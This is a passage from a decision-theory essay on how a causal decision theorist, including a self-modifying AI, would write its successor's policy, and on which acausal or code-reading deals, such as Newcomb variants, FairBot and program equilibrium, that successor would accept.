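Suppose the predictor uses a scan from after the change with probability *q* and an older scan otherwise, that it forecasts perfectly from either, and that the successor can't tell which scan it used. The CDT agent choosing a policy at 7am treats a forecast from the old scan as fixed. Let *r* be its probability that such a forecast put the million in the box. The two policies are worth, in dollars:

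- Taking one box: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000,000*r*(1 − *q*).
- Taking both: 1,000 + 1,000,000*r*(1 − *q*).

The terms with *r* cancel out. Taking one box is better when *q* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or when *q* is above 0.1%. A 1-in-500 chance that Omega looked at the new code is enough to make the successor take one box every time it faces this uncertainty, even when Omega used the old scan.

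This can lead a CDT agent to pay for information that makes it poorer. Suppose *q* is 1%. A successor that can't date the scan always takes one box, and Omega foresees this from either scan, so the successor always gets $1,000,000. A successor that can date the scan takes one box after a new scan and both after an old one. Omega foresees that too, so this successor gets $1,000,000 1% of the time and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $10,990. But by the agent's own calculation at 7am, knowing the date would gain the successor an extra $1,000 in the 99% of cases with an old scan. The agent would therefore pay up to $990 for information that lowers its average winnings by $989,010.

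The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose that a partner's contribution is worth *b* to the agent and that the agent's own part of the deal costs it *c*. The CDT agent writes a policy of doing its part when

*q* × *b* > *c*

where *q* is now the difference that the policy makes to the partner. It is the probability that the partner contributes if the agent adopts a policy of doing its part, minus the probability that the partner contributes if the agent adopts a policy of refusing. An accurate reader of the new code has a *q* close to 1, and a partner whose decision does not depend on the adoption has a *q* of zero. A faint physical influence is not enough. By 9am the rewriting may have slightly warmed the room where the predictor is working, but *q* stays at zero unless the policy makes the predictor more likely to contribute.

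| Deal | *b* | *c* | The successor does its part when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Counterfactual mugging, before the toss | $5,000 | $50 | 1% |
| Exchange of 100 units for 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 50% |

In the mugging, both amounts are half the sums that change hands, because each depends on a fair coin. The 1% threshold is equivalent to the earlier requirement of 50.5% accuracy, since a predictor with that accuracy expects payment from 50.5% of those who would pay and 49.5% of those who wouldn't, a difference of 1 percentage point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the twin's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2 whatever the agent does, and the agent's own cooperation lowers it by 1. The successor therefore cooperates only if it thinks the twin is more likely than not to be a copy from after the change.

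With several partners, the successor adds up the effects. In the donation game, it cooperates only if the choices of at least three other players depend on its rewriting. If 16 of the other 19 players are copies made before the change and three are copies made after it, the successor sends in a "C" and gives $2,000 to each of the 16, although it expects nothing from them in return.

An EDT agent applies a condition of the same form, but its *q* is the difference between two conditional probabilities, so any correlation can raise it. For an LDT agent, *q* is the difference its algorithm's output makes. If *q* is high enough, all three theories can recommend cooperating with a partner that the agent cannot influence at the time of the choice. But when the partner's evidence is older than the change, *q* can be close to 1 for an EDT or LDT agent but is zero for the successor, so no benefit is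 large enough to make the successor cooperate.

### Whether the successor would follow logical decision theory throughout

Arbital introduces the 7am formula with "in general we think this algorithm works out to", so the formula is an opinion, not a theorem. The text is a draft that Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2022.

One argument against the formula starts from the fact that a CDT agent chooses whatever causes the best results. Suppose that at 7am it can keep its present code, switch to the restricted successor that Arbital describes, or switch to full LDT. A full LDT agent takes one box even when Omega's scan is from 6am. Omega foresees this, so the full LDT agent gets $1,000,000, while the restricted successor gets $1,000. An agent that wants money should therefore switch to full LDT.

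The argument is right about which agent ends up richer. But it shows which one a CDT agent would choose only if switching to full LDT would *cause* Omega to fill the box. That would be true if Omega revised its forecast whenever an agent replaced its code. The forecast would then be an effect of the change, so the restricted successor would also take one box and the two would do equally well. If Omega instead keeps its forecast from the 6am scan, the CDT agent treats the contents of the box as fixed and calculates that full LDT would get $1,000 less than the restricted successor. In neither case does the CDT agent expect full LDT to do better. It may know that Omega has foreseen its decision, but an agent that counted this as a reason to decide differently would already not be using CDT.

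A better argument for full LDT is that the agent's options may be limited. If it can write any code it likes, it will include an exception for old scans, but if it must choose between full LDT and no change at all, it may well take full LDT. It expects full LDT to bring in $999,000 more than CDT for each Newcomb problem with a new scan, and $1,000 less for each one with an old scan. It would therefore choose full LDT as long as it expected fewer than 999 old scans for every new one.

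The exception might also take a lot of resources to implement. The successor has to keep a record of what its parent believed at 7am and find out where each predictor got its evidence. If the resources this takes are worth more than the exception is expected to save, a CDT agent has a causal reason to leave it out and write plain LDT. That is quite possible if each problem has $1,000 at stake and there are few old scans around. It is much less likely if the agent expects retro blackmail, where it thinks the exception saves it $50 million or more each time. So the claim that a CDT agent would never choose full LDT holds for an idealised agent that can write and run any program without using resources, but for a more limited agent it depends on the resources needed.

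The first half of the formula, "LDT about correlations formed after 7am", describes only how the successor behaves towards those who copy or examine it. The successor doesn't need to contain a working version of LDT, or the general account of logical counterfactuals that LDT still lacks. Its parent only has to trace how new code would spread, through copying and scanning, to the agents that will respond to it, and can do so with an ordinary causal graph drawn at 7am.

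### Environments that reward a particular kind of agent

The successor's form also depends on what its parent expects to meet. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon, who rewards only agents that choose alphabetically, would want its successor to choose that way. Arbital pairs Upsilon with Omicron, who hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. A CDT agent that expected to meet Omicron would want to stop using CDT, and almost any replacement would do. If Omicron hit LDT agents instead, the agent would avoid becoming an LDT agent.

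Arbital sets such cases aside as unfair because the outcome depends on an agent's algorithm and not only on how the agent is disposed to behave. This restriction is sensible for comparing decision theories, but a CDT agent choosing its own code has no reason to follow it. If the agent expects to be punished for running a certain algorithm, the punishment is a causal consequence of choosing that algorithm.

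The restriction also doesn't exclude every environment that would change the result. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a scenario called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent *would do in Newcomb's problem*. The demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there and leaves it empty if the agent would take one. Everyone does best to take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but agents who would take one box in Newcomb's problem then get $1,000, while those who would take both get $1,001,000. Since the demon responds only to how the agent would behave, the case seems fair even by Arbital's standard for functional decision theory, which allows outcomes to depend on how the agent would behave in any situation.

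The policy formula applies to this case unchanged. Suppose that at 7am the agent gives probability *n* to facing Newcomb's problem and probability *v* to facing Newcomb's Revenge, with a perfect scan after 7am in either case. A policy of taking one box in Newcomb's problem is worth 1,000,000*n* + 1,000*v* dollars, and a policy of taking both boxes in that problem is worth 1,000*n* + 1,001,000*v*. Taking one box is better only if *n* exceeds *v* by more than about 0.1%. An agent that thought the demon more likely than Omega would therefore write code that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem even after an 8am scan, contrary to Arbital's example.

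Schwarz considers the two scenarios equally far-fetched and thinks that, without more information about the world, nobody can say which disposition would do better. A reader of his post disagreed, because people often offer trust or power to those whose character they judge reliable, while hardly anyone punishes reliability. That seems right about human life, where being trustworthy is usually an advantage. An agent that expected its future to be similar would give *n* a much higher value than *v*, and its successor would take one box after an 8am scan, as in Arbital's example.

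## Why distant and pre-existing partners stay excluded

A predictor with an 8am scan responds to the code that the agent wrote at 7am, and so do people who give their trust to agents they judge reliable. A civilisation that no signal from the agent will ever reach cannot respond to it. The argument that a CDT agent would not turn itself into a trading partner for such a civilisation is short:

1. A CDT agent judges a change to its code by what the change causes.
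2. Nothing the agent does affects a civilisation beyond its causal reach, so that civilisation decides as it would have decided anyway.
3. An agent with a disposition to help the civilisation will spend resources on it that could have served the agent's own values.
4. The disposition therefore costs something and causes no return, so a CDT agent leaves it out of its successor.

In the earlier example of two civilisations, one devoted to reducing suffering and the other to art, each can give up 1 unit to produce 100 for the other. A CDT agent in charge of the first would adopt a giving policy only if *q* × *b* > *c*. *b* is 100 and *c* is 1, but *q* is zero because adopting the policy makes no difference to whether the art lovers give.

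Nearby partners can be excluded for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes during its life affects that forecast, so a CDT agent would not commit to taking one box, however early it considered the question.

Oesterheld reaches the same conclusion about distant partners. He urges people to promote the values of agents elsewhere in the "multiverse", meaning any universe large enough to hold many agents who can never interact. He accepts that most of this does not follow for a causal decision theorist. A CDT agent's precommitment does not cover extraterrestrials in distant regions, or other people now alive, because nobody made them from a future version of the agent. He allows one partial exception, which depends on an interpretation of quantum mechanics.

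EDT and LDT agents reject different premises. An EDT agent can agree that it has no effect on the art lovers, but it does not judge a change by its effects alone. If the art lovers run the same algorithm as the agent, an LDT agent denies that they would have decided the same way had that algorithm given a different output. A CDT agent has to accept both premises, so any gap in the argument would have to be in the claim that the change has a downside or the claim that its benefit is zero.

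The agent could lose less by cooperating if and only if the other side cooperates, which according to Oesterheld is the policy people usually have in mind when they discuss acausal trade. If the agent could predict the art lovers perfectly, and began 10% confident that they would give, it would lose 0.1 units on average under this policy instead of 1. But it would still gain nothing in return, so refusing is better. The two policies tie only if the agent is certain that the art lovers will not give, and even then it would have to use some resources to work out what they will do.

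The zero, on the other hand, must be exact for the argument to hold for every possible benefit. An agent that saw a 2% chance that its signals would get through and that the art lovers would then match its policy would have a *q* of 2% and would write a policy of giving. If the benefit were a million units, any chance above one in a million would be enough. But such an agent would be hoping to influence its partner causally, which is not acausal trade.

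### A mark that makes its bearers cooperate

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) asks how agents can cooperate when they are not identical and never interact. He imagines a "mystical brand X", a mark that compels whoever bears it to cooperate with any other bearer, so two bearers can cooperate without any contact. Armstrong says that, from a causal perspective, an agent offered the mark should clearly refuse it, although a common ancestor of the two agents would want both of them to take it.

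Suppose the art lovers already bear the mark and will help any civilisation they believe to be a bearer. If the agent takes the mark, it must give up 1 unit, but the art lovers' belief about it doesn't change, because they never learn that it took the mark. The agent would therefore prefer that they believe it is a bearer without its taking the mark. This assumes that the mark affects only its bearer. If the mark could detect a new bearer at any distance and make existing bearers help, taking it would cause help to arrive, and a CDT agent would take it.

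There are no such marks, so Armstrong looks for a belief that could serve the same purpose. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents will make it true when both believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents who believe that they will choose alike both cooperate, so the belief comes true. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, both defect, each expecting to exploit the other, and the belief turns out false. Under Armstrong's own decision theory, an agent should accept a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same.

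He points out that CDT can also be seen as resting on a self-confirming linking, namely that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. Two CDT agents who believe this both defect, and the result gives neither any reason to think the belief was wrong. They would do better if both believed that they would choose alike. But one agent adopting that belief does not make the other adopt it, so for a CDT agent the belief has the same drawback as the mark.

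Armstrong adds that it would be foolish for anyone in this situation to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who would not cooperate in return. If the art lovers trade only with those who would trade with them, and if they judge the agent correctly, they will give it nothing. The agent then keeps only its 1 unit, while two civilisations that trade in the same position each gain 99.

### Would an AI correct its own decision theory?

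Some people expect this handicap to be temporary. They think an AI that starts out with CDT and can improve itself will eventually notice that its decision theory shuts it out of valuable trades, then find a better theory and switch to it. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that a powerful AI would soon stop using CDT, which can seem to support this view.

A version of this view appears in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), an essay that argues against CDT. A reader called Dweomite imagines two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who decide to commit in advance to a policy for all problems like Newcomb's. They arrive at something that looks much like LDT, without ever doubting CDT. Another reader, dxu, replies that their new theory would be son-of-CDT, which would still not account for any prediction Omega made before they talked, and that a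 CDT agent therefore has "no real way" to fix itself.

The optimistic view is wrong about what counts as a better theory, because the AI has to compare the alternatives using the decision theory it already has. Suppose it studies two civilisations that each gain 99 units by trading with each other. It can see that they are richer than it is, but by its own theory each was lucky to have a partner that gives, and then wasted 1 unit on giving in return. The AI therefore does not regard the trades it misses as a fault in its code. Carlsmith describes the same defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that Omega gives better options to people who will choose irrationally, and those who take both boxes make the best of a worse situation.

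Greater intelligence would not change the result either. A smarter AI could estimate more accurately how likely the art lovers are to give, but it would use the same estimate for both policies, so giving would still be 1 unit worse. Experience would not help, because the AI never learns what the art lovers decided.

An argument like Carlsmith's might still persuade an AI to give up CDT, as such arguments have persuaded some philosophers. The AI would then be changing its mind about what makes a choice rational, and whether it is open to doing so depends on its design. Oesterheld thinks the main way to get an AI to cooperate with distant agents is to ensure that it reasons by the right decision theory, whether developers program the theory directly or it results from other design choices. He suspects that work on this could be among the most valuable projects for people who want to do good.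 The work would be much less important if every capable AI corrected its decision theory on its own.

### "If I change, my counterpart changes too"

Suppose CDT agents of similar design run both civilisations, and each is considering whether to rewrite itself as a trader. One might reason that if it rewrites itself, its counterpart will too and both will gain 99 units, and that otherwise neither will gain anything.

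This uses the conditional probability P(counterpart changes | I change), which may well be close to 1. A CDT agent instead uses P(I change □→ counterpart changes), which equals the unconditional probability that the counterpart changes. The agent is in the same position as each of Soares and Fallenstein's two players after the copying, and like them it declines to change.

Carlsmith argues for treating such a correlation as a kind of control. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players are identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs in separate rooms. Either one can make words appear on the other's whiteboard by writing them on its own. Carlsmith thinks defecting would be crazy, because the programs cannot make different choices from each other.

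Dweomite objects that one of the two matching outcomes is also impossible. If the program in fact defects, then "if it had cooperated" supposes a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the twin would have cooperated and that it would have defected. The impossibility of a mismatch therefore does not by itself settle which kind of "if" an agent should use, though this does not show that defecting is wise. A CDT agent uses the causal kind for every choice, including choices about its own code.

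Carlsmith also says that his argument works equally well before and after the copying. Self-modification therefore adds nothing. An agent that accepts the argument can give the 1 unit without modifying itself. An agent that rejects the argument when deciding whether to give has the same reason to reject it when deciding whether to become a giver.

Oesterheld makes a related point about agents that do take correlations into account and hope to gain by rewriting themselves to do the opposite of what others do. If such an agent's decisions already correlate with those of the others, its rewriting is evidence that they are rewriting themselves too, without causing them to. This counts against the plan because it suggests that more of the others will defect. If there is no correlation already, rewriting gives the agent no control over the others, just as nobody can make the 100th digit of pi a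 6 by committing to write down that digit and then writing a 6.

The number of partners makes no difference to a CDT agent. Oesterheld supposes that there are a billion correlated agents and that one agent's cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. An EDT agent can then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if it does. A CDT agent counts its effect on each of them as zero, so the total is also zero.

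### Indifference to what lies outside the future

Vladimir Nesov, another reader of Carlsmith's essay, suggests thinking of a CDT agent as one that does not care about events outside its future light cone, the region that a signal leaving the agent now could reach. This gives the right decision in the example of the two civilisations. If *p* is the probability that the art lovers give, the agent compares 100*p* − 1 with 100*p*. If it did not care what the art lovers did, it would compare −1 with 0. The second option is better by 1 in both cases, so the agent writes the same successor.

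The comparison also fits the way the successor treats old and new scans differently. As time passes, more events drop out of a CDT agent's future, and it acts as if it had stopped caring about them. Nesov says that self-modification stops further loss but does not reverse past loss. To reverse past loss, the agent would have to give its successor a concern that the agent itself no longer acts on, and it has no reason to do that. A civilisation that was always out of reach was never in the agent's future, so the successor has no earlier concern to preserve.

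Taken literally, though, the suggestion is too strong. Suppose a CDT agent wants at least one great library to survive somewhere in the universe. If it comes to believe that a distant civilisation probably has one, it will put less effort into protecting its own. An agent that did not care about distant events would have no reason to do this. The CDT agent cares about the distant library, but it will not give anything up to change what happens there, because it thinks it cannot.

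Nesov's comparison holds best when the value of what happens in one region does not depend on what happens in another, as in the 100-for-1 exchange. In those cases, it is another reason to doubt that an AI would outgrow the limit. An AI that gets better at predicting the world corrects its false beliefs but does not usually acquire new goals, and trading with the art lovers would require something closer to a new goal.

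### Two routes that do not depend on rewriting

An agent might make these deals because it is not certain that CDT is correct. Oesterheld notes that even firm defenders of CDT should give the alternatives some probability, and he cites Johannes Treutlein's argument that the alternatives then dominate the calculation in a large enough universe. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues develop this idea using a version of Newcomb's problem in which an altruistic agent chooses between boxes of a life-saving cure. The first box certainly holds one dose, and the second holds ten or none. With a 99% reliable predictor, taking only the second box is better by 8.8 lives according to EDT, while taking both is better by 1 life according to CDT. An agent with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT that weighs the theories by those credences would take both boxes. But if its choice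 is also evidence about what many other agents will do in similar problems, the stakes rise for EDT and stay the same for CDT. About 1,025 other agents are enough to make taking only the second box the better choice, even if the agent's doing so makes each of them only 1% more likely to do the same. By the same weighting, an agent should accept the 100-for-1 exchange if its credence in EDT, multiplied by the difference that its giving makes to the conditional probability of the art lovers' giving, is more than 1%. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether agents should hedge between decision theories, partly because an agent may also be uncertain about how to hedge, which threatens an infinite regress. If hedging is right, the agent's credence in EDT already gives it a reason to accept the exchange, and it can do so with its present code. An agent that is certain of CDT has no such credence,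 so it has no reason to write hedging into its successor.

The other route, open even to an agent that is certain of CDT, is to give some probability to being a simulation. Suppose the art lovers decide by simulating the agent, and the simulation shares the original's values. Giving then gains 100 units if the agent is the simulation and loses 1 unit if it is the original, so CDT recommends giving when the agent's probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 101. Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to partners that merely resemble the agent. In one of their examples, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, who decides twice. She treats the twin as running three simulations of her each time, and so gives herself a 6 in 7 chance of being one of the simulations. They also prove that if a partner's behaviour can jump abruptly in response to a small change in the agent's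 policy, there are problems where no reasonable set of beliefs of this kind makes CDT recommend the policy that would have been best in advance. Where the approach works, the agent still uses CDT and has not rewritten anything. It gives because it thinks that its giving may physically cause the art lovers to give, so an agent that is sure it is the original turns the deal down.

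## Deals that the successor would accept

A CDT agent that is certain of its theory, and certain that it is the original, would still write its successor to help some partners. These are the partners whose actions depend on which policy the agent adopts, so *q* is above zero for them. The most obvious ones are the agent's later copies and the agents it goes on to build.

### Descendants that lose contact

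Suppose a CDT agent cares equally about reducing suffering and about art. It adopts its new policy at 7am and later builds two ships, each run by a new agent, to settle regions so far apart that eventually no signal can pass between them. Specialists are easier to build, so one ship's agent cares only about reducing suffering and the other's only about art, anywhere in the universe. Centuries later, each has done nearly all it can for its own cause in its own region. Each could now give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 100 units of what the other values.

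Two unmodified CDT agents would refuse to give. Their ancestor could foresee this at 7am, and it values mutual giving at 198 units, so its policy is to build agents that give.

When the two ships give, they look just like the civilisations that trade without contact, because each helps a partner that it will never hear from again and neither gift affects the other. In the ships' case, however, a single earlier choice caused both gifts. Oesterheld draws the donation game with copies in the same way, with an arrow from the precommitment to each player's decision and no arrows between the decisions. A CDT agent on one of the ships would ignore the correlation between the gifts, but the ancestor produced that correlation on purpose.

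This is why Armstrong said that a common ancestor would want both of its descendants to bear brand X, even though neither would accept the brand for itself. The ancestor of the two ships writes the code for both, so it doesn't need a mystical brand.

A common ancestor may want its successors to do more than trade. Strangers accept a deal only if each expects to gain from it, but an ancestor that cares equally about both sides only needs the total to rise. Armstrong's discussion of the Sleeping Beauty problem gives an example, in which a woman may wake on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. He doubts that her Monday self would obviously give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three. But on Sunday, if she cared equally about both later selves, she would want her Monday self to do it, even though her Tuesday self gives nothing back. The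 ancestor of the ships would likewise want the first ship to give up 1 unit for 100, even if the second ship had broken down and could never return the favour.

If the descendants are selfish copies, it matters whom the ancestor counts as itself. Armstrong compares such copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries. In the four-step copying case, an agent that cared only about the original's payoff would have had the original exploit the copy if the code could tell them apart. An ancestor that thinks it has an equal chance of waking up as either player would choose mutual cooperation instead. Armstrong points out that selfishness has no single clear meaning in these cases. How the successor treats its copies can therefore depend on a view about personal identity, which CDT doesn't supply.

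Armstrong also says that a commitment fails to carry over if the later self has forgotten it or has different preferences. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can commit both of her later selves, but her Monday self can't commit her Tuesday self, because the Tuesday self won't remember Monday. Similarly, once the ships have lost contact, neither can bind the other to anything new. They can still handle unforeseen opportunities, as long as both have kept the record of the ancestor's beliefs and values that its general rule requires.

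The number of possible partners can grow very large. Arbital notes that every agent built by a successor's descendants keeps the same cut-off. Two descendants built 500 years apart by different branches of the family are therefore both causally downstream of 7am. They can cooperate without having heard of each other, provided each has good enough reason to think the other is also a descendant.

### Branches that split after the change

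Oesterheld's exception for causal decision theorists relies on the same kind of family. According to the Everett, or "many-worlds", interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches in which different things happen. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists agreed with this interpretation. If it is correct, huge numbers of near-copies of every agent come into existence all the time.

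A CDT agent also has causal reasons to commit its future selves, such as its self tomorrow and its self in 30 years, to cooperating with one another. This commitment carries over into every branch that splits off afterwards, so the agent would end up cooperating with many agents that it cannot affect from its own branch. Oesterheld concludes that a weaker version of his case for cooperation across the multiverse "seems" to apply to causal decision theorists after all. It is weaker because it covers only the agent's own later selves, and not those in branches that had already split off when the agent made its commitment.

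As he says, the agent's commitment is a common cause of what its later selves do in all of these branches. But his argument doesn't show that those later selves have anything to exchange.

Suppose that before the split the agent wants to minimise suffering and values all branches equally. If its later selves inherit this goal, each will reduce suffering in its own branch, which is what the others want it to do. None has to sacrifice anything for the others, and unmodified CDT agents would behave the same way. The agent might still gain by coordinating its later selves. For example, if it wants at least one great library to survive somewhere, it could plan to build libraries in some branches and do other work in the rest. Its later selves would then be dividing labour towards a shared goal, with no conflict for a trade to resolve.

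Selfish later selves have conflicting interests but cannot help each other. If an agent cares only about what happens to it in its own branch, no one in another branch can benefit it. Oesterheld makes the general point, in listing the preconditions for his kind of cooperation, that nobody can benefit agents who do not care about the part of the multiverse the would-be benefactor is in.

So the exception matters only if the later selves come to value different things and care about those things in other branches. This could easily happen to a person. In one branch she spends a year in a museum and comes to care above all about art, and in another she spends it in a hospital and comes to care only about suffering. Suppose the two branches have equal weight and each self can again give up 1 unit to produce 100 for the other's cause. What she would want before the split depends on how she views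 these changes. The illustrative figures below measure the gain compared with neither self giving.

| What she values before the split | Both selves give | Only the art-loving self gives |
|---|---|---|
| Only less suffering | 99 | 100 |
| Less suffering and art equally | 198 | 99 |

If she cares only about suffering before the split, her best policy is to make the art-loving self work for her old cause for nothing in return. The policy formula gives the same result because it ranks policies by the values the agent had when it adopted one. This policy protects her goals from change and has little to do with trade. She would choose mutual giving if she valued both causes, or if she trusted her later selves to have good reasons for whatever they came to care about. She might also choose it because she couldn't enforce a one-sided arrangement. A person can perhaps get her future selves to honour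 a fair exchange, but not to give up what they care about for nothing.

In a 2017 series of posts on acausal trade, Armstrong discusses a related deal that he thinks an agent should refuse. Someone tells the agent that it had a 50% chance of being born with completely different values and suggests that it serve those values to some extent. Armstrong replies that the agent could not have gained by agreeing at any moment in its existence, so "never-existence insurance always arrives too late". The later selves in Oesterheld's exception are different because someone existed before their values diverged, and she could expect to gain from a deal between them.

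### Strangers who read the code

A stranger's choice can also depend on the rewriting if the stranger finds out what the new code does, so a partner doesn't have to be related to the successor or younger than it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that Arbital discusses, reading a face is enough. A traveller is dying in the desert when a selfish driver offers to take her to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. No court will enforce her promise to pay, but the driver is very good at detecting lies. If the traveller is a CDT agent, she will have no reason to pay once she is in town. The driver sees this in her face and leaves her behind.

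An EDT agent has the same problem, because once it reaches the town it no longer treats paying as evidence about whether it will be rescued. The successor pays, as long as it adopted its policy before the driver looked at it. If the successor values its life at $1,000,000, a policy of paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of rescue by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Computer programs can go further and read each other's source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) examines a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that do this before they move. The payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz, who first studied the game in 2004, considered a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Critch calls it IsMeBot. Two IsMeBots get 2 each,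 and anyone who replaced one of them with a different program would get at most 1. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither side could do better by switching programs.

This equilibrium is fragile. If someone adds an irrelevant comment to one of the programs, or writes one in Python and the other in C++, the two no longer match and both defect. FairBot is more robust. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. So it will cooperate with a program that always cooperates, as long as it can search through long enough proofs, and defect against one that always defects.

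When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate. This is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question, himself included, all got it wrong at first.

Löb's theorem explains this. It says that if a formal system such as the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p*. Let *p* be the claim that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. We can prove from the code that if *p* has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. By Löb's theorem, *p* is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

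The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proves a version for proofs of limited length, showing that if two programs each cooperate when they find a proof that the other will, they will cooperate with each other as long as their limits are high enough, however different their code is. This avoids a problem Oesterheld describes, in which each agent has to predict the other before it can decide and the predictions can loop forever. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on agreements between agents with no causal channel between them, recommends proofs over simulations because two agents that simulate each other can nest simulations without end, while a proof about both can be finite.

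Critch concludes that causal decision theory is not an adequate framework for describing such play, because a program benefits from being cooperative when its opponent reads its code, before it makes its cooperative move. This is a fair objection to a CDT agent that chooses its move at the last moment. By then the opponent has finished reading, so defecting is better by 1, and an opponent that can prove this will defect too.

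A program equilibrium is an equilibrium in the choice of programs, and a CDT agent can choose its program well if it does so before anyone reads the code. Against a FairBot, submitting another FairBot causes the opponent to cooperate and yields a payoff of 2, while submitting a program that always defects yields 1. A CDT agent that expects to face a FairBot therefore has an ordinary causal reason to become one.

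The best choice of program depends on the mix of opponents. Suppose a share *s* of them are FairBots, a share *u* cooperate unconditionally, and the rest always defect. A FairBot's expected payoff is then 1 + *s* + *u*, and that of a program that always defects is 1 + 2*u*, so being a FairBot is better when *s* is greater than *u*. A program that cooperated with FairBots and exploited unconditional cooperators would do better than either, and a CDT agent would write it if it could.

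The successor can make a deal only with a stranger whose choice depends on what it reads in the successor's code, such as another FairBot, an LDT agent or the successor of another CDT agent. An unmodified CDT agent could read all of a FairBot's code and still defect, because nothing it learned would make cooperating better for it. The FairBot would find no proof that the agent would cooperate, so it would defect too.

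### Two successors with different cut-offs

Two successors that began as strangers will usually have changed at different times. Whether they can make a deal depends on what each has learned about the other since changing. The following case applies the policy formula and is not a result from the literature.

Suppose A and B are CDT agents who will play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. A rewrites itself on Monday. On Tuesday, B reads A's new code and then rewrites itself. Both move on Wednesday. A has an accurate scan of B from Sunday but has seen nothing of B since.

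On Tuesday, B works out that A's move will depend on the code A wrote on Monday and the scan from Sunday, and that B can no longer affect either. Defecting is therefore better by 1, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so B writes code that defects. B would do this even if A's code cooperated whenever A predicted that B would cooperate, because A's prediction will be based on the Sunday scan.

A can foresee all this on Monday. It knows that B will read its new code, so B is on the near side of A's cut-off, and A would write cooperative code if that would cause B to cooperate. But B will defect whatever it reads, so A also writes code that defects, and each gets 1. Fox makes the general point that if one agent is going to defect and the other is smart enough to predict it, neither will cooperate.

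Now suppose A will see B's new code on Wednesday morning, before either moves. On Monday, A can adopt the policy of cooperating if and only if B's new code cooperates with it. When B reads this policy on Tuesday, it finds that writing cooperative code will cause A to cooperate and get B 2, while any other code will get B 1. B writes cooperative code, and each gets 2.

A could not have waited until Wednesday to decide. An unmodified CDT agent that saw B's cooperative code would defect and take the 3. B would have known this on Tuesday and would not have written cooperative code.

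| What A sees before moving | B's policy | A's policy | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Sunday scan | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| B's new code | Cooperate | Cooperate if B's code does | 2, 2 |

It may also be uncertain whether A will see the new code. Let *r* be the probability that it does, and suppose B won't know whether A has seen it. If A hasn't seen B's code, its move can't reward B for what B wrote, so A's best policy is to defect. Cooperating is therefore worth 2*r* to B and defecting is worth 1, so B cooperates when *r* is above 50%. If *r* is 80%, B can expect 1.6 and A 2.2, because one time in five A defects against a cooperator. B can see this in A's code but accepts it because it would otherwise get only 1. A gets the larger share because it committed itself first.

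B doesn't have to read A's code before rewriting itself. If both have already turned themselves into FairBots without knowing of each other, and they exchange code on Wednesday before moving, they will cooperate. But each agent's move has to depend on the other's rewriting, so information must travel in both directions. Two LDT agents, however, could cooperate on Wednesday without any further contact if each had an accurate scan of the other from Sunday and knew that the other had one too.

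### Whether these deals are acausal trade

A contributor to the discussion *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* says that the word "acausal" is "terribly misleading" if each agent can verify that the other will comply. That seems right about A and B, and about programs that exchange source code. They have to inspect each other's code before they can cooperate, much as two parties read a contract before performing it. The word also seems odd for the hitchhiker's deal. She pays after the ride, so her payment can't cause it, but she got the ride because the driver looked at her face, and few people would call that trading without contact.

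*"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) reserves that term for agents whose futures do not interact. Armstrong compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room with one against a copy in another universe. Only the copies in neighbouring rooms will interact after they decide. In a reply, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the underlying phenomenon is the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ, though he considers this a minor quibble about terminology.

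By Armstrong's test, the exchange between the two ships is fully acausal, and so is one between the museum-goer and her other self in the hospital branch. But the test covers only what happens after the decisions, and these partners share a past. In one of his 2017 posts, Armstrong describes acausal trade more strictly, with other agents who "truly know nothing about you" beyond a statistical idea of what kinds of agents exist. None of the successor's partners fits this description, because the rewriting must have affected each of them in some way, even if it only supplied the code they run.

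The two ships come closest to acausal trade. They cannot affect each other when they give, they have different values, and each can reason correctly about what the other will do. This matches the usual definition, but it is doubtful that the ships are the ones trading. Their ancestor controlled both sides and set the terms by its own values, like a parent dividing an estate. A third civilisation with the same values and opportunities could not join the arrangement by reasoning in the same way, because the ancestor's rewriting did not affect what that civilisation would give.

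## Whether a later change could remove the limit

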